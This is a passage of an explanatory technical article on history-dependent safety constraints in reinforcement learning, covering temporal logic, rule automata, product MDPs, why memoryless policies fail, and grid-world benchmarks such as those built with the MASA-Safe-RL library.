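# Benchmark environments for temporally extended safety constraints in reinforcement learning

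## What is a safety rule that depends on history, and how is it written down?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also restricts what the agent may do along the way. Many of these restrictions apply to a single moment, such as not touching lava or not hitting a pedestrian. Others depend on order or timing. For example, a hospital robot must not enter the ward before it has passed the disinfection station, and a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within thirty steps. The robot's current position is not enough to tell whether it has broken its rule, because that depends on where it went earlier.

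Under a temporally extended safety constraint, or history-dependent rule, whether an action is a violation depends on both the current state and what happened earlier in the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Researchers test agents on such rules in benchmark environments. These are simulated worlds, often just a grid of a few hundred cells, where a program can log every step and detect every violation.

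### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. In a grid world, the state is typically the agent's cell, the actions are the four directions and perhaps "stay", and a slippery floor makes the outcome of a move uncertain. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

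A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. A memoryless policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ based only on the current environment state $s$. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

Reward alone leaves no separate place for safety, so much of the field works with a constrained MDP (CMDP). This model adds a cost function $c(s, a)$ and a limit $d$:

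$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the summed cost, on average, at or below $d$. Some versions also discount the cost. MASA's *Core Concepts*, the introductory page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, recommends the budget form for resource limits and for safety on average, where an occasional breach may be acceptable. It distinguishes this from absolute safety, under which a single visit to an unsafe state disqualifies a policy.

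The cost function in the formula takes only the current state and action. This works for lava but not for the hospital robot, whose step into the ward should have a cost on one day and none on another. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, trace many constraints of this kind to a state representation that leaves out something relevant. Anyone judging a benchmark therefore has to consider the state description as well as the rule, because history dependence is determined by both. "Do not drive more than a hundred steps without recharging" depends on history if the state is a position on a map. If the state also includes a battery gauge, the agent can check the same rule from the current state alone.

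### Labels, traces and temporal logic

Environments come with labels, which are true-or-false properties of a state, such as "bomb", "water" or "speeding". Rules are written in terms of these labels rather than coordinates, so the same rule applies to any map that has the labels. A labelling function $L$ assigns to each state the set of labels that hold there. As the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the episode produces a trace, the sequence $L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), \dots$.

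The most common language for rules about traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs. It takes the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\to$) and adds operators for time:

- Always, $G$: $G\,\neg lava$ means that the agent never stands on lava.
- Eventually, $F$: $F\, goal$ means that the agent reaches the goal at some point.
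- Next, $X$: $X\, door$ means that the agent is at the door one step from now.
- Until, $U$: $\neg \mathit{office}\; U\; kitchen$ means that the agent stays out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses exact definitions that refer to positions in the trace. The formula $X\varphi$ holds at position $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at position $i+1$. The formula $\varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2$ holds at $i$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some position $j \ge i$ and $\varphi_1$ holds at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$. The operator $F\varphi$ abbreviates "true until $\varphi$", and $G\varphi$ abbreviates "not eventually not $\varphi$".

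This definition of "until" requires the second event to happen. A robot that stays in the corridor forever, in neither office nor kitchen, violates $\neg \mathit{office}\; U\; kitchen$. A rule that only forbids entering the office before the kitchen needs the weak until, $W$, which drops this requirement. The formula $\varphi_1\, W\, \varphi_2$ holds if $\varphi_1\, U\, \varphi_2$ holds or if $\varphi_1$ holds forever. "Do not enter A before B" is therefore written $\neg A\; W\; B$.

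### Bad prefixes and the rule automaton

A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which the requirement is broken whatever follows. Every violation of a safety property therefore has a first step at which it becomes irreparable. The requirement $F\,goal$ is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the agent might still reach the goal. Neither is the strong until, since the robot in the corridor could still walk into the kitchen at any moment.

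The simplest safety properties are invariants, which require that the system never be in a bad state, and some earlier authors equated safety with them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that a common notion of safe exploration, in which the agent never visits an undesirable state, is technically only an invariance property. In their example of a water tank, the rule that the level must never fall below one litre is an invariant. The rule that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds is also a safety property, but whether closing the valve now would break it depends on how long the valve has been open, which its current position doesn't show.

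To detect a violation, a program has to recognise bad prefixes as they occur. It does not have to store the whole trace, because it can treat two prefixes as the same if every possible continuation gets the same verdict after either one. If this sorts the prefixes into finitely many groups, the safety property is regular, and a deterministic finite automaton with one state per group can follow the trace. The automaton starts in a fixed state, moves to its next state with each new set of labels, and enters a violation state exactly when a bad prefix is complete. The automaton for a safety rule is called its rule automaton.

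Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, but LTL cannot express every regular safety property. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that their method for enforcing regular safety properties therefore covers more than LTL. For example, a rule that forbids the agent from passing through a gate whenever a bell has rung an odd number of times needs only three automaton states, but no LTL formula can express it. Some safety properties cannot be expressed by any finite automaton. "Never deliver more parcels than you have collected" requires an unbounded counter, but if an episode lasts at most a hundred steps, the counter cannot exceed a hundred and a finite automaton is enough.

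For "do not enter A before B" the groups are easy to find. Before either event, the robot still owes a visit to B. Once B has occurred, nothing can go wrong any more. Once A has occurred first, nothing can be put right. That gives three states and these transitions:

| Current automaton state | New labels include B | New labels include A but not B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: B not yet seen | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
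| $q_1$: B seen | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$: violated | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

Take an episode in which the robot crosses an empty cell, visits B, crosses another empty cell and enters A. The automaton starts in $q_0$, stays there for the first step, moves to $q_1$ at B and remains in $q_1$ to the end, so the rule holds. In another episode the robot crosses an empty cell, enters A, goes to B and returns to A. The automaton moves from $q_0$ to $q_2$ at the second step, where the bad prefix "nothing, A" is complete, and the later visit to B changes nothing. Both episodes have the robot in A at the fourth step. In the first that step is innocent, and only the automaton's state records why. (Adding this state to the environment's own state yields the product MDP, in which the rule becomes an invariant.)

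### The kinds of rule

Most of the history-dependent rules in the environments fall into six kinds, which the table lists alongside the invariant. In the formulas, $F_{\le 10}$ means "within ten steps" and $G_{\le m}$ means "now and for the next $m$ steps"; both are shorthand for long chains of $X$.

| Kind | Example | Formula | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Never step on lava | $G\,\neg lava$ | Nothing |
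| Precedence | Do not enter A before B | $\neg A\; W\; B$ | Whether B has occurred |
| Trigger | After $a$, never $b$ | $G(a \to G\,\neg b)$ | Whether $a$ has occurred |
| Duration | Once the valve opens, keep it open for three steps | $G((closed \wedge X\,open) \to (XX\,open \wedge XXX\,open))$ | How long ago the valve opened, up to three steps |
| Response with a deadline | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps | $G(bomb \to F_{\le 10}\, medic)$ | Whether a response is due, and how many steps remain |
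| Count | Be in A for at most three steps in all | $\neg F(A \wedge XF(A \wedge XF(A \wedge XF\,A)))$ | The number of steps in A so far |
| Sliding window | Do not enter A within $m$ steps of a visit to B | $G(B \to G_{\le m}\,\neg A)$ | The number of steps since the last B |

Several of these kinds of rule predate their use in reinforcement learning. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, extracted 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and identified 22 recurring patterns. They call the invariant "global avoidance", precedence "past avoidance", the trigger "future avoidance" and the count "upper restricted avoidance". The patterns could produce 1,154 of the 1,251 formal mission specifications that the team collected. This suggests that people ask robots for a limited range of things, but the patterns also cover goals and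 patrols, so the figure does not measure how well the avoidance patterns do alone. Software engineers had named some of the forms even earlier. The pattern table in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) matches avoidance, avoidance-until and reaction to the classic terms absence, precedence and response.

Benchmark designers use similar categories. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020) introduced HazardWorld, an environment with three families of constraint. "Budgetary" constraints limit how often the agent may visit certain states, so they are counts in the table's terms. "Sequential" constraints are triggers, because they make states unsafe once some condition has been met. "Relational" constraints set a minimum distance from certain objects. If the agent can see where those objects are, relational constraints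 are invariants, and only the budgetary and sequential constraints test memory.

Some kinds of rule require much more memory than others. Precedence and trigger rules need one bit, which changes at most once in an episode. Timed rules need a clock. Among Goodall and Belardinelli's grid-world rules, an invariant ("avoid all bomb cells") has an automaton with 2 states, a duration rule ("on reaching a bomb, stay there for one more step") has 4, and a deadline rule has 22. The deadline rule requires the agent to reach a medic cell and stay there for two steps, within ten steps of reaching a bomb. The 22 states could come from ten countdown values, each paired with whether the agent had just been on a medic cell, plus one state for "nothing due" and one for "violated".

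The submarine example comes from the same paper, which uses the Atari game Seaquest with the rule $G(diver \to F_{\le 30}\, \mathit{surface})$. Goodall and Belardinelli give its automaton 31 states in one place and 32 in another; thirty countdown values plus "nothing due" and "violated" make 32. One countdown is enough even if the submarine picks up several divers, because surfacing by the earliest deadline also meets the later ones. A rule that counts events in a sliding window is harder to compress. For "at most two alarms in any ten steps", the agent must know when each recent alarm occurred, since each drops out of the window at its own time.

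A response rule is a safety rule only if it has a deadline. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), which translates instructions for robots into LTL, includes the pattern $G(a \to F\,b)$: if $a$ occurs, $b$ must occur at some later point. No finite trace can break this rule, because $b$ may still occur after the trace ends. With a deadline, a bad prefix is complete as soon as the last permitted step passes without $b$. An episode that ends before the deadline contains no bad prefix. If an agent touches a bomb three steps before the end of the game and has more than three steps to respond, it has not, strictly speaking, broken the rule.

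Formulas for these rules are easy to get wrong, which is one reason Menghi and colleagues compiled their catalogue. For the duration rule about the bomb, Goodall and Belardinelli print $(\neg B \wedge XB) \to XB$, which is true of every trace; the rule described beside it is $G((\neg B \wedge XB) \to XXB)$. *MightyPPL* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying timed specifications, includes a sliding-window pattern that lets a robot visit one location only if it has not visited another within the last $m$ time units, but the printed formula appears to lack the "not". The count formula in the table depends on what counts as a visit. It counts steps spent in A, so an agent that enters A once and stays there for four steps breaks it, but a person who says "at most three visits" probably means entries. The automaton in a benchmark's code therefore defines the rule, and the formula in the paper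 is evidence of what that rule is.

### Prohibitions and ordered tasks

Order also appears in what an agent is supposed to achieve, and there the same words can hide two different requirements. Menghi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should visit the kitchen and the office in that order. An engineer might write

$$F(kitchen \wedge F\,\mathit{office}),$$

which asks for a visit to the kitchen and a visit to the office after it. A robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen, then back to the office satisfies the formula. If the first trip to the office was unacceptable, the engineer has to add $\neg \mathit{office}\; U\; kitchen$, and the same route now fails at its first step. The order was a goal in the first formula, and the addition turned it into a prohibition as well.

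The prohibition can also be written on its own as $\neg \mathit{office}\; W\; kitchen$, which forbids entering the office before the kitchen. A robot that never leaves its charger in the corridor obeys this rule, and it obeys every rule in the table above as long as the charger has none of the labels used in those rules. It fails the ordered task, but no finite record of its behavior can prove this, because the robot could still set out later.

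Logicians call a requirement that something must happen a liveness requirement, and every temporal logic formula is the conjunction of a safety part and a liveness part. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) bases its learning method on this division. One of its tasks sends a simulated robot to a first goal $g_1$ and then to a second goal $g_2$, and keeps it out of a region $o_1$ until it has reached $g_1$. The ban has the form $\neg o_1\, U\, g_1$, which combines a safety rule, $\neg o_1\, W\, g_1$ (the robot must stay out of the region as long as it has not reached $g_1$), with a liveness requirement, $F\,g_1$ (it must eventually reach $g_1$).

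In reinforcement learning, the designer usually rewards the ordered task and handles the prohibition separately, with a cost or a filter on actions. An agent may therefore need memory to earn its reward but not to stay safe. For example, a robot that must collect a key, open a door and never touch lava has a sequential task, but its safety rule is an invariant. In the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent needs memory for both. It earns reward by visiting coloured regions in a fixed order, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. To obey the safety rule, the agent has to remember only how many of its most recent steps it spent on a bomb, not which colours it has visited.

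## Why can a memoryless policy not obey such a rule?

Three cells lie in a row: A on the left, J in the middle and B on the right. The agent starts in J and steps left or right. It earns a reward for entering A, which ends the episode, but it must not enter A before B. To earn the reward without breaking this rule, the agent must go to B, return to J and then enter A. On this route, it leaves J to the right the first time and to the left the second. A memoryless policy chooses actions based only on the current cell, so its action probabilities in J are the same on both visits.

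A deterministic memoryless policy always moves the agent in the same direction from J. If that direction is left, the agent enters A on its first move and breaks the rule. If it is right, the agent moves back and forth between J and B forever. The second policy obeys the rule, so the difficulty is obeying it while still collecting the reward.

Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the agent goes right from J with probability $p$ and always comes back from B. With probability $1-p$ its very first move leads into A and breaks the rule. Otherwise it reaches B, and from then on nothing can go wrong, but back in J it still goes right with probability $p$. Each time it does so it makes a needless round trip of two steps. The average number of these trips is

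$$\sum_{k \ge 0} k\, p^k (1-p) = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.95$ the agent breaks the rule in 5% of episodes, and after its first visit to B it makes 19 needless round trips on average, or 38 steps. The table gives results for other values of $p$. The last column is for episodes that stop after 100 moves.

| $p$ | Episodes that break the rule | Average needless steps after first reaching B | Episodes that reach A after B within 100 moves |
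|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 38 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 198 | 38% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,998 | 5% |

No value of $p$ brings the last column much above 90%, but an agent that remembers one bit, whether it has been to B, scores 100%. A penalty on the step from J to A doesn't help the memoryless agent either, because it only makes the agent less likely to enter A, whether or not it has been to B.

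For some rules, a memoryless policy cannot even comply. Suppose the agent patrols the same three cells forever, and must visit both A and B within the first four steps and return to each within four steps of every visit. It therefore has to alternate between the two ends. One bit of memory is again enough, because the agent only needs to remember which end it visited last and go to the other. A deterministic memoryless policy reaches only one end. A randomised one has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct choices in a row after its first, so it is almost certain to break the rule before long. Goodall and Belardinelli note that under rules more complex than an invariant, memoryless policies may miss the required safety probability, or may reach it only by giving up reward.

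### Putting the rule into the state

The remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. In the product MDP of an environment and a rule, each state is a pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $q$ is the state of the rule automaton. Actions and rewards stay as they were. In Goodall and Belardinelli's definition, written here in the notation used above, the transition function is

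$$P^{\otimes}\big((s', q') \mid (s, q), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta$ is the automaton's transition function. The environment moves exactly as before, and the automaton then takes one step on the labels of the cell that the agent has just reached. All the randomness comes from the environment.

The automaton also has to process the labels of the starting cell. An agent that starts in B has already met its obligation, so its first pair is $(B, q_1)$, not $(B, q_0)$. Goodall and Belardinelli's formal definition leaves this step out of the initial states, although their formula for the safety probability includes it. The definition and the formula agree whenever the starting cell has no labels, as in the example.

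Three cells and three automaton states ($q_0$ for "B not yet seen", $q_1$ for "B seen", $q_2$ for "violated") make nine pairs, of which the agent can reach five:

| Pair | How the agent gets there | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| $(J, q_0)$ | It starts here | Right |
| $(B, q_1)$ | Right from J | Left |
| $(J, q_1)$ | Back from B | Left |
| $(A, q_1)$ | Left from J, after a visit to B | None: reward, no violation |
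| $(A, q_2)$ | Left from J on the first move | None: reward, rule broken |

J now appears in two pairs, with a different best action in each. A policy that depends only on the current pair can go right in $(J, q_0)$ and left in $(J, q_1)$, which is all the task requires. The rule is now an invariant that forbids entering any pair whose second part is $q_2$. The safety probability is therefore one minus the probability of ever reaching such a pair.

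Could a policy with still more memory, say of the whole route so far, do better? It could not lower the chance of a violation. Let $v(s, q)$ be the smallest probability of ever breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from the pair $(s, q)$, however much it remembers. For violated pairs $v = 1$. For all others,

$$v(s, q) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; v\big(s', \Delta(q, L(s'))\big).$$

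The equation holds because, once the agent is in $(s, q)$, nothing else about its past affects where the next move leads or whether a later step will complete a bad prefix. A policy that picks a minimising action in every pair therefore does as well as any policy can, and it needs to know only the current pair. If several actions tie, the policy can pick any of them, because a run that keeps postponing a bad prefix and never completes one is still safe.

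The result extends beyond safety. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that deterministic memoryless policies on the product are enough to maximize the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Because LTL can also require that something happen infinitely often, they use an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite traces, not one that only detects bad prefixes.

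Maximising reward under a limit on violations is a slightly different problem, in which the policy may have to randomise even on the product. In the three-cell example with a limit of 5% and a discount factor below 1, the best policy goes straight to A in 5% of episodes because the reward then comes two moves sooner. It violates the rule as often as the limit allows, although always complying would delay the reward by only those two moves.

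### The price of memory

An environment with $|S|$ states and a rule automaton with $|Q|$ states give a product of up to $|S| \cdot |Q|$ states. With the 22-state deadline rule from Goodall and Belardinelli's grid worlds, a 100-cell map gives up to 2,200 product states. Usually the agent can reach only some of them, and a program need not list the rest. Hau and Abate's planner computes a product state only when the search reaches it, which avoids building the whole product in advance. In their view, this removes the scaling problem caused by the automaton, but a learner that keeps a separate value for every product state still has to gather experience for each one that matters.

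Sliding windows are much more expensive than simple counts. Consider the rule that the agent may be outside a zone in at most 3 of the last 20 steps. Before each move the previous 19 steps matter, and the number of 19-step histories with at most three steps outside is

$$\binom{19}{0} + \binom{19}{1} + \binom{19}{2} + \binom{19}{3} = 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1{,}160.$$

The smallest automaton merges a few of these. If the agent was outside only once, 19 steps ago, that step leaves the window before it can contribute to a violation, so this history is equivalent to one with no steps outside. After all such mergers, $\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$ states remain, plus one for "violated". In general, a limit of $k$ steps in any window of $w$ needs $\binom{w}{k}$ states besides the violated one, so a limit of three steps in any hundred would need 161,700. By contrast, "at most three steps outside in the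 whole episode" needs only four states and the violated one.

The same growth appears in problems without a map. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and receives a noisy reward for each choice. Every block of $w$ consecutive actions must belong to a permitted set, so the learner's state is its last $w-1$ actions. With $m$ actions, there can be up to $m^{w-1}$ states, or 100,000 for ten actions and a window of six. Planning over $T$ rounds by working backwards from the end takes time proportional to $T m^w$.

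Without this memory, a learner constantly breaks the rule. In one of Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, a program recommends categories of short videos, and no category may appear too often within a recent window. Over 5,000 recommendations, a learner that ignored the limit broke it about 4,241 times per run and earned an average reward of 0.498. A learner penalized for violations did hardly better, with about 4,163. A third learner ruled out any choice that would break the limit given its recent recommendations. It had no violations, and its average reward was 0.488, about 2% lower than that of the learner that ignored the limit.

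These large numbers mainly increase computation, and have much less effect on the amount of experience the agent needs, as long as it knows the rule. In the bandit problem, the learner can predict exactly how each action changes the list of recent actions, so it has nothing to learn about these changes. Hosseini and colleagues' bound on lost reward depends on the number of steps between permitted histories, which is on the order of $w$ for many common constraints, and not on the number of histories. Goodall and Belardinelli's method for estimating unknown dynamics has a similar property. The number of visits its guarantee requires for each state and action grows with $|S|$, not with $|S| \cdot |Q|$. The rule has an effect mainly through the number of steps the method must look ahead to foresee a violation, which grows with the deadline.

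The agent can also learn from one observed move as if it had made that move in every automaton state. If it steps from J to A after visiting B, the automaton's transition table also gives the result of the same step without that visit. Goodall and Belardinelli take this technique, called counterfactual experience, from earlier work on reward machines, which are automata that determine the agent's reward.

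### Other reasons for needing history

In the three-cell example, the agent sees exactly which cell it is in and needs memory only because of the rule. An agent may also need memory because it cannot see where it is, even if the rule does not depend on the past. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tests this case on a 7×7 grid. The agent should reach a goal cell quickly, and each step in an unsafe cell has a cost of 1. Instead of its cell, the agent receives one of five observations: "safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal". Many cells produce the same observation, and one in ten observations and three in ten moves are random.

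The learner in this experiment keeps a window with its current observation and up to four earlier observations and actions. With no earlier steps in the window, the average discounted reward was 1.599 and the average discounted cost was about twice the limit of 0.692, exceeding it by 0.682. With four earlier steps, the reward rose to 3.329 and the excess fell to 0.237. The excess did not disappear, partly because Zaccaria and colleagues average over all 10,000 policies the algorithm produced, including the early ones. If the agent sees its cell, a memoryless policy gets a reward of 4.162 and stays within the limit. The history is an inefficient substitute for the missing coordinate, because five observations and four actions give $5^5 \cdot 4^4 = 800{,}000$ possible full-length windows for a world of 49 cells.

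A short window can work on this grid because old observations become less useful over time. The paper's guarantee assumes filter stability, which means that two agents with different beliefs about where they are come to agree as they receive the same new observations. Under this assumption, the error from cutting off the history shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer. The assumption fails for the rule "do not enter A before B" if the automaton's state counts as hidden. If one agent visited B a thousand steps ago and another never did, the same thousand uneventful observations since then bring them no closer to agreement on whether A is open. No fixed-length window is therefore enough for a precedence rule, though a single bit recording whether the agent has visited B is sufficient.

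The constraint's scope is a third source of history dependence. In an ordinary CMDP, the limit applies to the expected cost from the start of the episode, and a memoryless policy, possibly randomised, can be optimal. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, impose the stricter requirement that, after every history that can occur, the expected cost from that point on must stay below a limit that depends on the current state. Someone who supervises a delivery robot might want this because a low average cost over all trips does not guarantee a low expected cost once the robot has turned into a crowded passage.

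Their example has three states and resembles the three cells. The process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and both lead to $s_3$. There the agent chooses between action $a$, which does nothing, and action $b$, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from $s_1$ and 1 from the other two states. A memoryless policy must never choose $b$, because choosing it with any positive probability would exceed the limit for episodes that began in $s_1$, so it earns nothing. An agent that remembers where it started can choose $b$ after $s_2$ and $a$ after $s_1$. It earns $\gamma/2$ on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and stays within every limit. The history matters, even though the agent sees the state perfectly and the cost of each action depends only on that state, because the limit at $s_1$ still applies after the agent leaves it.

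Gan and Mandal also show that finding the best memoryless policy for such constraints is NP-hard, even approximately and even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every instance. When memory is allowed, they give an algorithm that comes close to the best reward and runs in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The agent carries two numbers instead of its full history, the reward and the cost that it still has to produce, and updates them after every move.

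The agent therefore needs a different summary of the past for each cause. It needs the automaton's state for a history-dependent rule, a belief about where it is when its position is hidden, and a running target for a limit that must hold again from every point. It may need more than one of these. For example, an agent that cannot see the labels also doesn't know which state its rule automaton is in.

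### When the current state is enough

An agent can obey a history-dependent rule without memory if the state already records the relevant event. Suppose B holds a token that disappears when the agent picks it up, and the agent's state includes what is left on the map. Then J with the token still on the map and J without it are different states, and a memoryless policy solves the three-cell task. The memory is now part of the environment's state, which adds as many states as the product would have. A memoryless policy can also score perfectly if a benchmark adds the automaton's state to what the agent sees.

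The layout may also force the order. If B lies between J and A, so that the row is J, B, A, every path to A passes through B, and even an agent that moves at random will obey the rule. Such an environment includes a precedence rule but does not test memory.

Suppose the original row also had a corridor cell C that gave a second connection from B to A. The agent could then walk from J to B to C to A without entering any cell twice, so a memoryless policy could assign one direction to each cell along the way. When moves always succeed and the only reward lies at the end of the route, a deterministic memoryless policy can obey the rule and reach the goal if and only if some permitted route visits no cell more than once. If an agent following such a policy returns to a cell, it repeats its earlier move there and goes in a circle. In the original row, the only permitted route to A passes through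 J twice.

This is less reliable on slippery floors, because in a large room a slip may carry the agent from the part of its route before B to the part after B. An agent with memory would turn back, but a memoryless one would carry on to A. A sufficient condition that also covers slips can be checked by computing the best policy on the product. If every cell has an action that is best in all the automaton states in which the agent can arrive there without having broken the rule, the agent can always take that action and loses nothing by having no memory. The condition fails at J in the three-cell example.

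For some sliding-window rules, constant behavior is enough. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the best plan repeats one action throughout if any mixture of two permitted windows is permitted, any rotation of a permitted window is permitted, returns diminish as the action grows, and the number of rounds is a multiple of $w$. For example, a machine that may use 20 units of power in any ten steps can use 2 in each. The rule about the zone does not qualify, because the agent is either inside or outside and cannot be 15% outside. If it is instead outside with a probability of 15% at each step, independently of the other steps, a given window of 20 steps has a 35% chance of containing more than three steps outside.

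### What recurrent networks can replace

In environments with large or continuous state spaces, designers often give the agent a recurrent neural network, which updates its internal state at each step using the previous state and the newest input. Such a network can learn to carry the information that the automaton would otherwise provide. Goodall and Belardinelli use one in their version for image-based tasks, which builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment. They add an output that predicts whether a step violates the rule and train the whole model on that prediction. The internal state then has to retain whatever the prediction depends on, such as how long ago the submarine picked up a diver, and the policy can use that information without a product MDP.

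With the network, the policy doesn't need the automaton as an input. Training still requires the automaton to identify violations, because the cost that the network learns to predict comes from the automaton's violation state. Evaluators also need the automaton to measure compliance afterwards, since a network that has lost the record of a visit to a bomb would also fail to detect the missed deadline.

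The network's memory is also an approximation. An automaton that tracks visits to B retains a visit for any number of steps, but a network learns to retain it only if training rewards this. Such learning is hard when many steps separate the visit from its consequence, or when the agent seldom reaches the situation where the visit matters. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore extend their guarantees to this setting only on the assumption that the learned model is accurate enough.

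Unlike an automaton, however, a recurrent network can combine many unclear observations into an estimate of the agent's position, which the agent on the 7×7 grid lacked. An automaton needs correct labels at every step and cannot recover a label that the agent missed.

It is hard to tell from the Seaquest experiments how much an agent loses by relying on a learned memory. Goodall and Belardinelli's method earned more reward than its competitors and kept violations low on the 30-step deadline, but every agent in that comparison used the DreamerV3 architecture and so had the same kind of recurrent memory. Measuring the loss would require training the same agent with and without the automaton's state as an input.

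## What do the grid worlds ask the agent to do?

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields, which correct an agent's unsafe actions, on two grid worlds. The first is a 9×9 grid with walls, four bombs and several coloured regions. At each step, a robot moves one cell north, south, east or west. It earns a reward for visiting all the coloured regions in a given order and receives a penalty for breaking either of two safety rules. It must not crash into a wall, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps.

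The wall rule is an invariant, so its automaton needs only two states. The bomb rule needs four. Three of them record how many consecutive steps the agent has spent on a bomb so far (zero, one or two), and the fourth records a violation.

Whether the bomb rule constrains the robot depends on where the bombs are. The robot has no action for staying put, so it leaves its cell at every step unless it runs into a wall, which the first rule forbids. It can therefore spend three steps in a row on bombs only if some bomb cells are adjacent. If no two of the four bombs were adjacent, any robot that avoided the walls would obey the bomb rule without any memory. Anyone rebuilding this grid should take the layout from the code that Alshiekh and colleagues released, and look there for the sizes of the reward and the penalty, which their description of the experiment does not give.

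The second grid has 15×9 cells, two coloured regions, an opponent that circles the centre, and no bombs. The robot must visit the regions in order without crashing into a wall or the opponent. The no-crash requirement is an invariant as long as the state includes the opponent's position.

The same paper also has a water tank experiment, where the controller must wait three time steps between changes of the inflow switch.

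### Flags in a fixed order

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a grid in which the agent collects flags in a prescribed order. If the agent takes a flag out of order, the automaton for the task enters a trap state, and the task can no longer be completed. The flags therefore combine a goal with a prohibition, whereas the colours in the 9×9 grid set only a goal.

For three flags, an automaton that tracks the whole task needs five states, one each for zero, one, two and three flags collected and one for the trap. An automaton that checks only the prohibition needs four, because "two collected" and "three collected" can be a single state. Once the agent has the first two flags in the right order, it can no longer take a flag too early.

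As with the token in the three-cell example, the agent needs the automaton's state only if its own state does not show which flags remain.

### How MASA-Safe-RL separates the rule from the map

In both of these examples, the rule comes with the map. MASA-Safe-RL (the first four letters stand for "Multi and Single Agent") is a software library that lets researchers apply different rules to the same map. *MASA-Safe-RL* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as being in very early development, so researchers should state which version they used.

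MASA documents three layers in the library. A labelling function reads labels off an observation, a cost function turns the labels into a number, and a constraint keeps an internal state that it updates from the labels at every step. The constraint can be as simple as a running sum of costs, or it can contain a rule automaton. The map produces only the labels, so a researcher can replace the constraint without changing the map.

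An automaton in the library is a list of numbered states with conditions on the transitions between them. Each condition is a statement about the current labels, such as "bomb" or "not bomb". According to the comments in MASA-Safe-RL's *Source code for masa.common.ltl*, the library has no operators for always, eventually, next or until. Researchers therefore build each automaton by hand.

Such an automaton stays in its current state if the labels satisfy none of the conditions. If they satisfy several, it takes the first matching transition the program finds, according to MASA-Safe-RL's *DFA* reference page. Two conditions that overlap by mistake can therefore change the rule without producing an error.

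The cost is 1 on every step that ends in the violation state, and 0 otherwise. The automaton cannot leave that state, so every later step also has a cost of 1. In a 250-step episode, an agent that breaks the rule at step 10 accumulates a cost of 241, while one that breaks it at step 240 accumulates 11.

When the constraint is an automaton, the library also adds the automaton's state to the agent's observation, so the agent acts in the product MDP. To test the agent's own memory, an experimenter has to remove that state from the observation.

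### The tabular environments

Goodall and Belardinelli used this library for the tabular experiments in *RECREG*. The table combines their descriptions of the environments with the library's documentation. "Target" is the safety probability they required of an agent.

| Environment | States | Source of chance | Longest episode | Reward | Rules (automaton states) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
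| Media Streaming | 20 | Packets arrive and leave at random | 40 steps | −1 for each "fast" action | The buffer never becomes empty (2) | 96% |
| Bridge Crossing | 400 (20×20) | 4% slip | 400 steps | 1 at a goal, which ends the episode | Never enter lava (2) | 95% |
| Bridge Crossing V2 | 400 (20×20) | 4% slip | 400 steps | As above | Never enter lava (2) | 99% |
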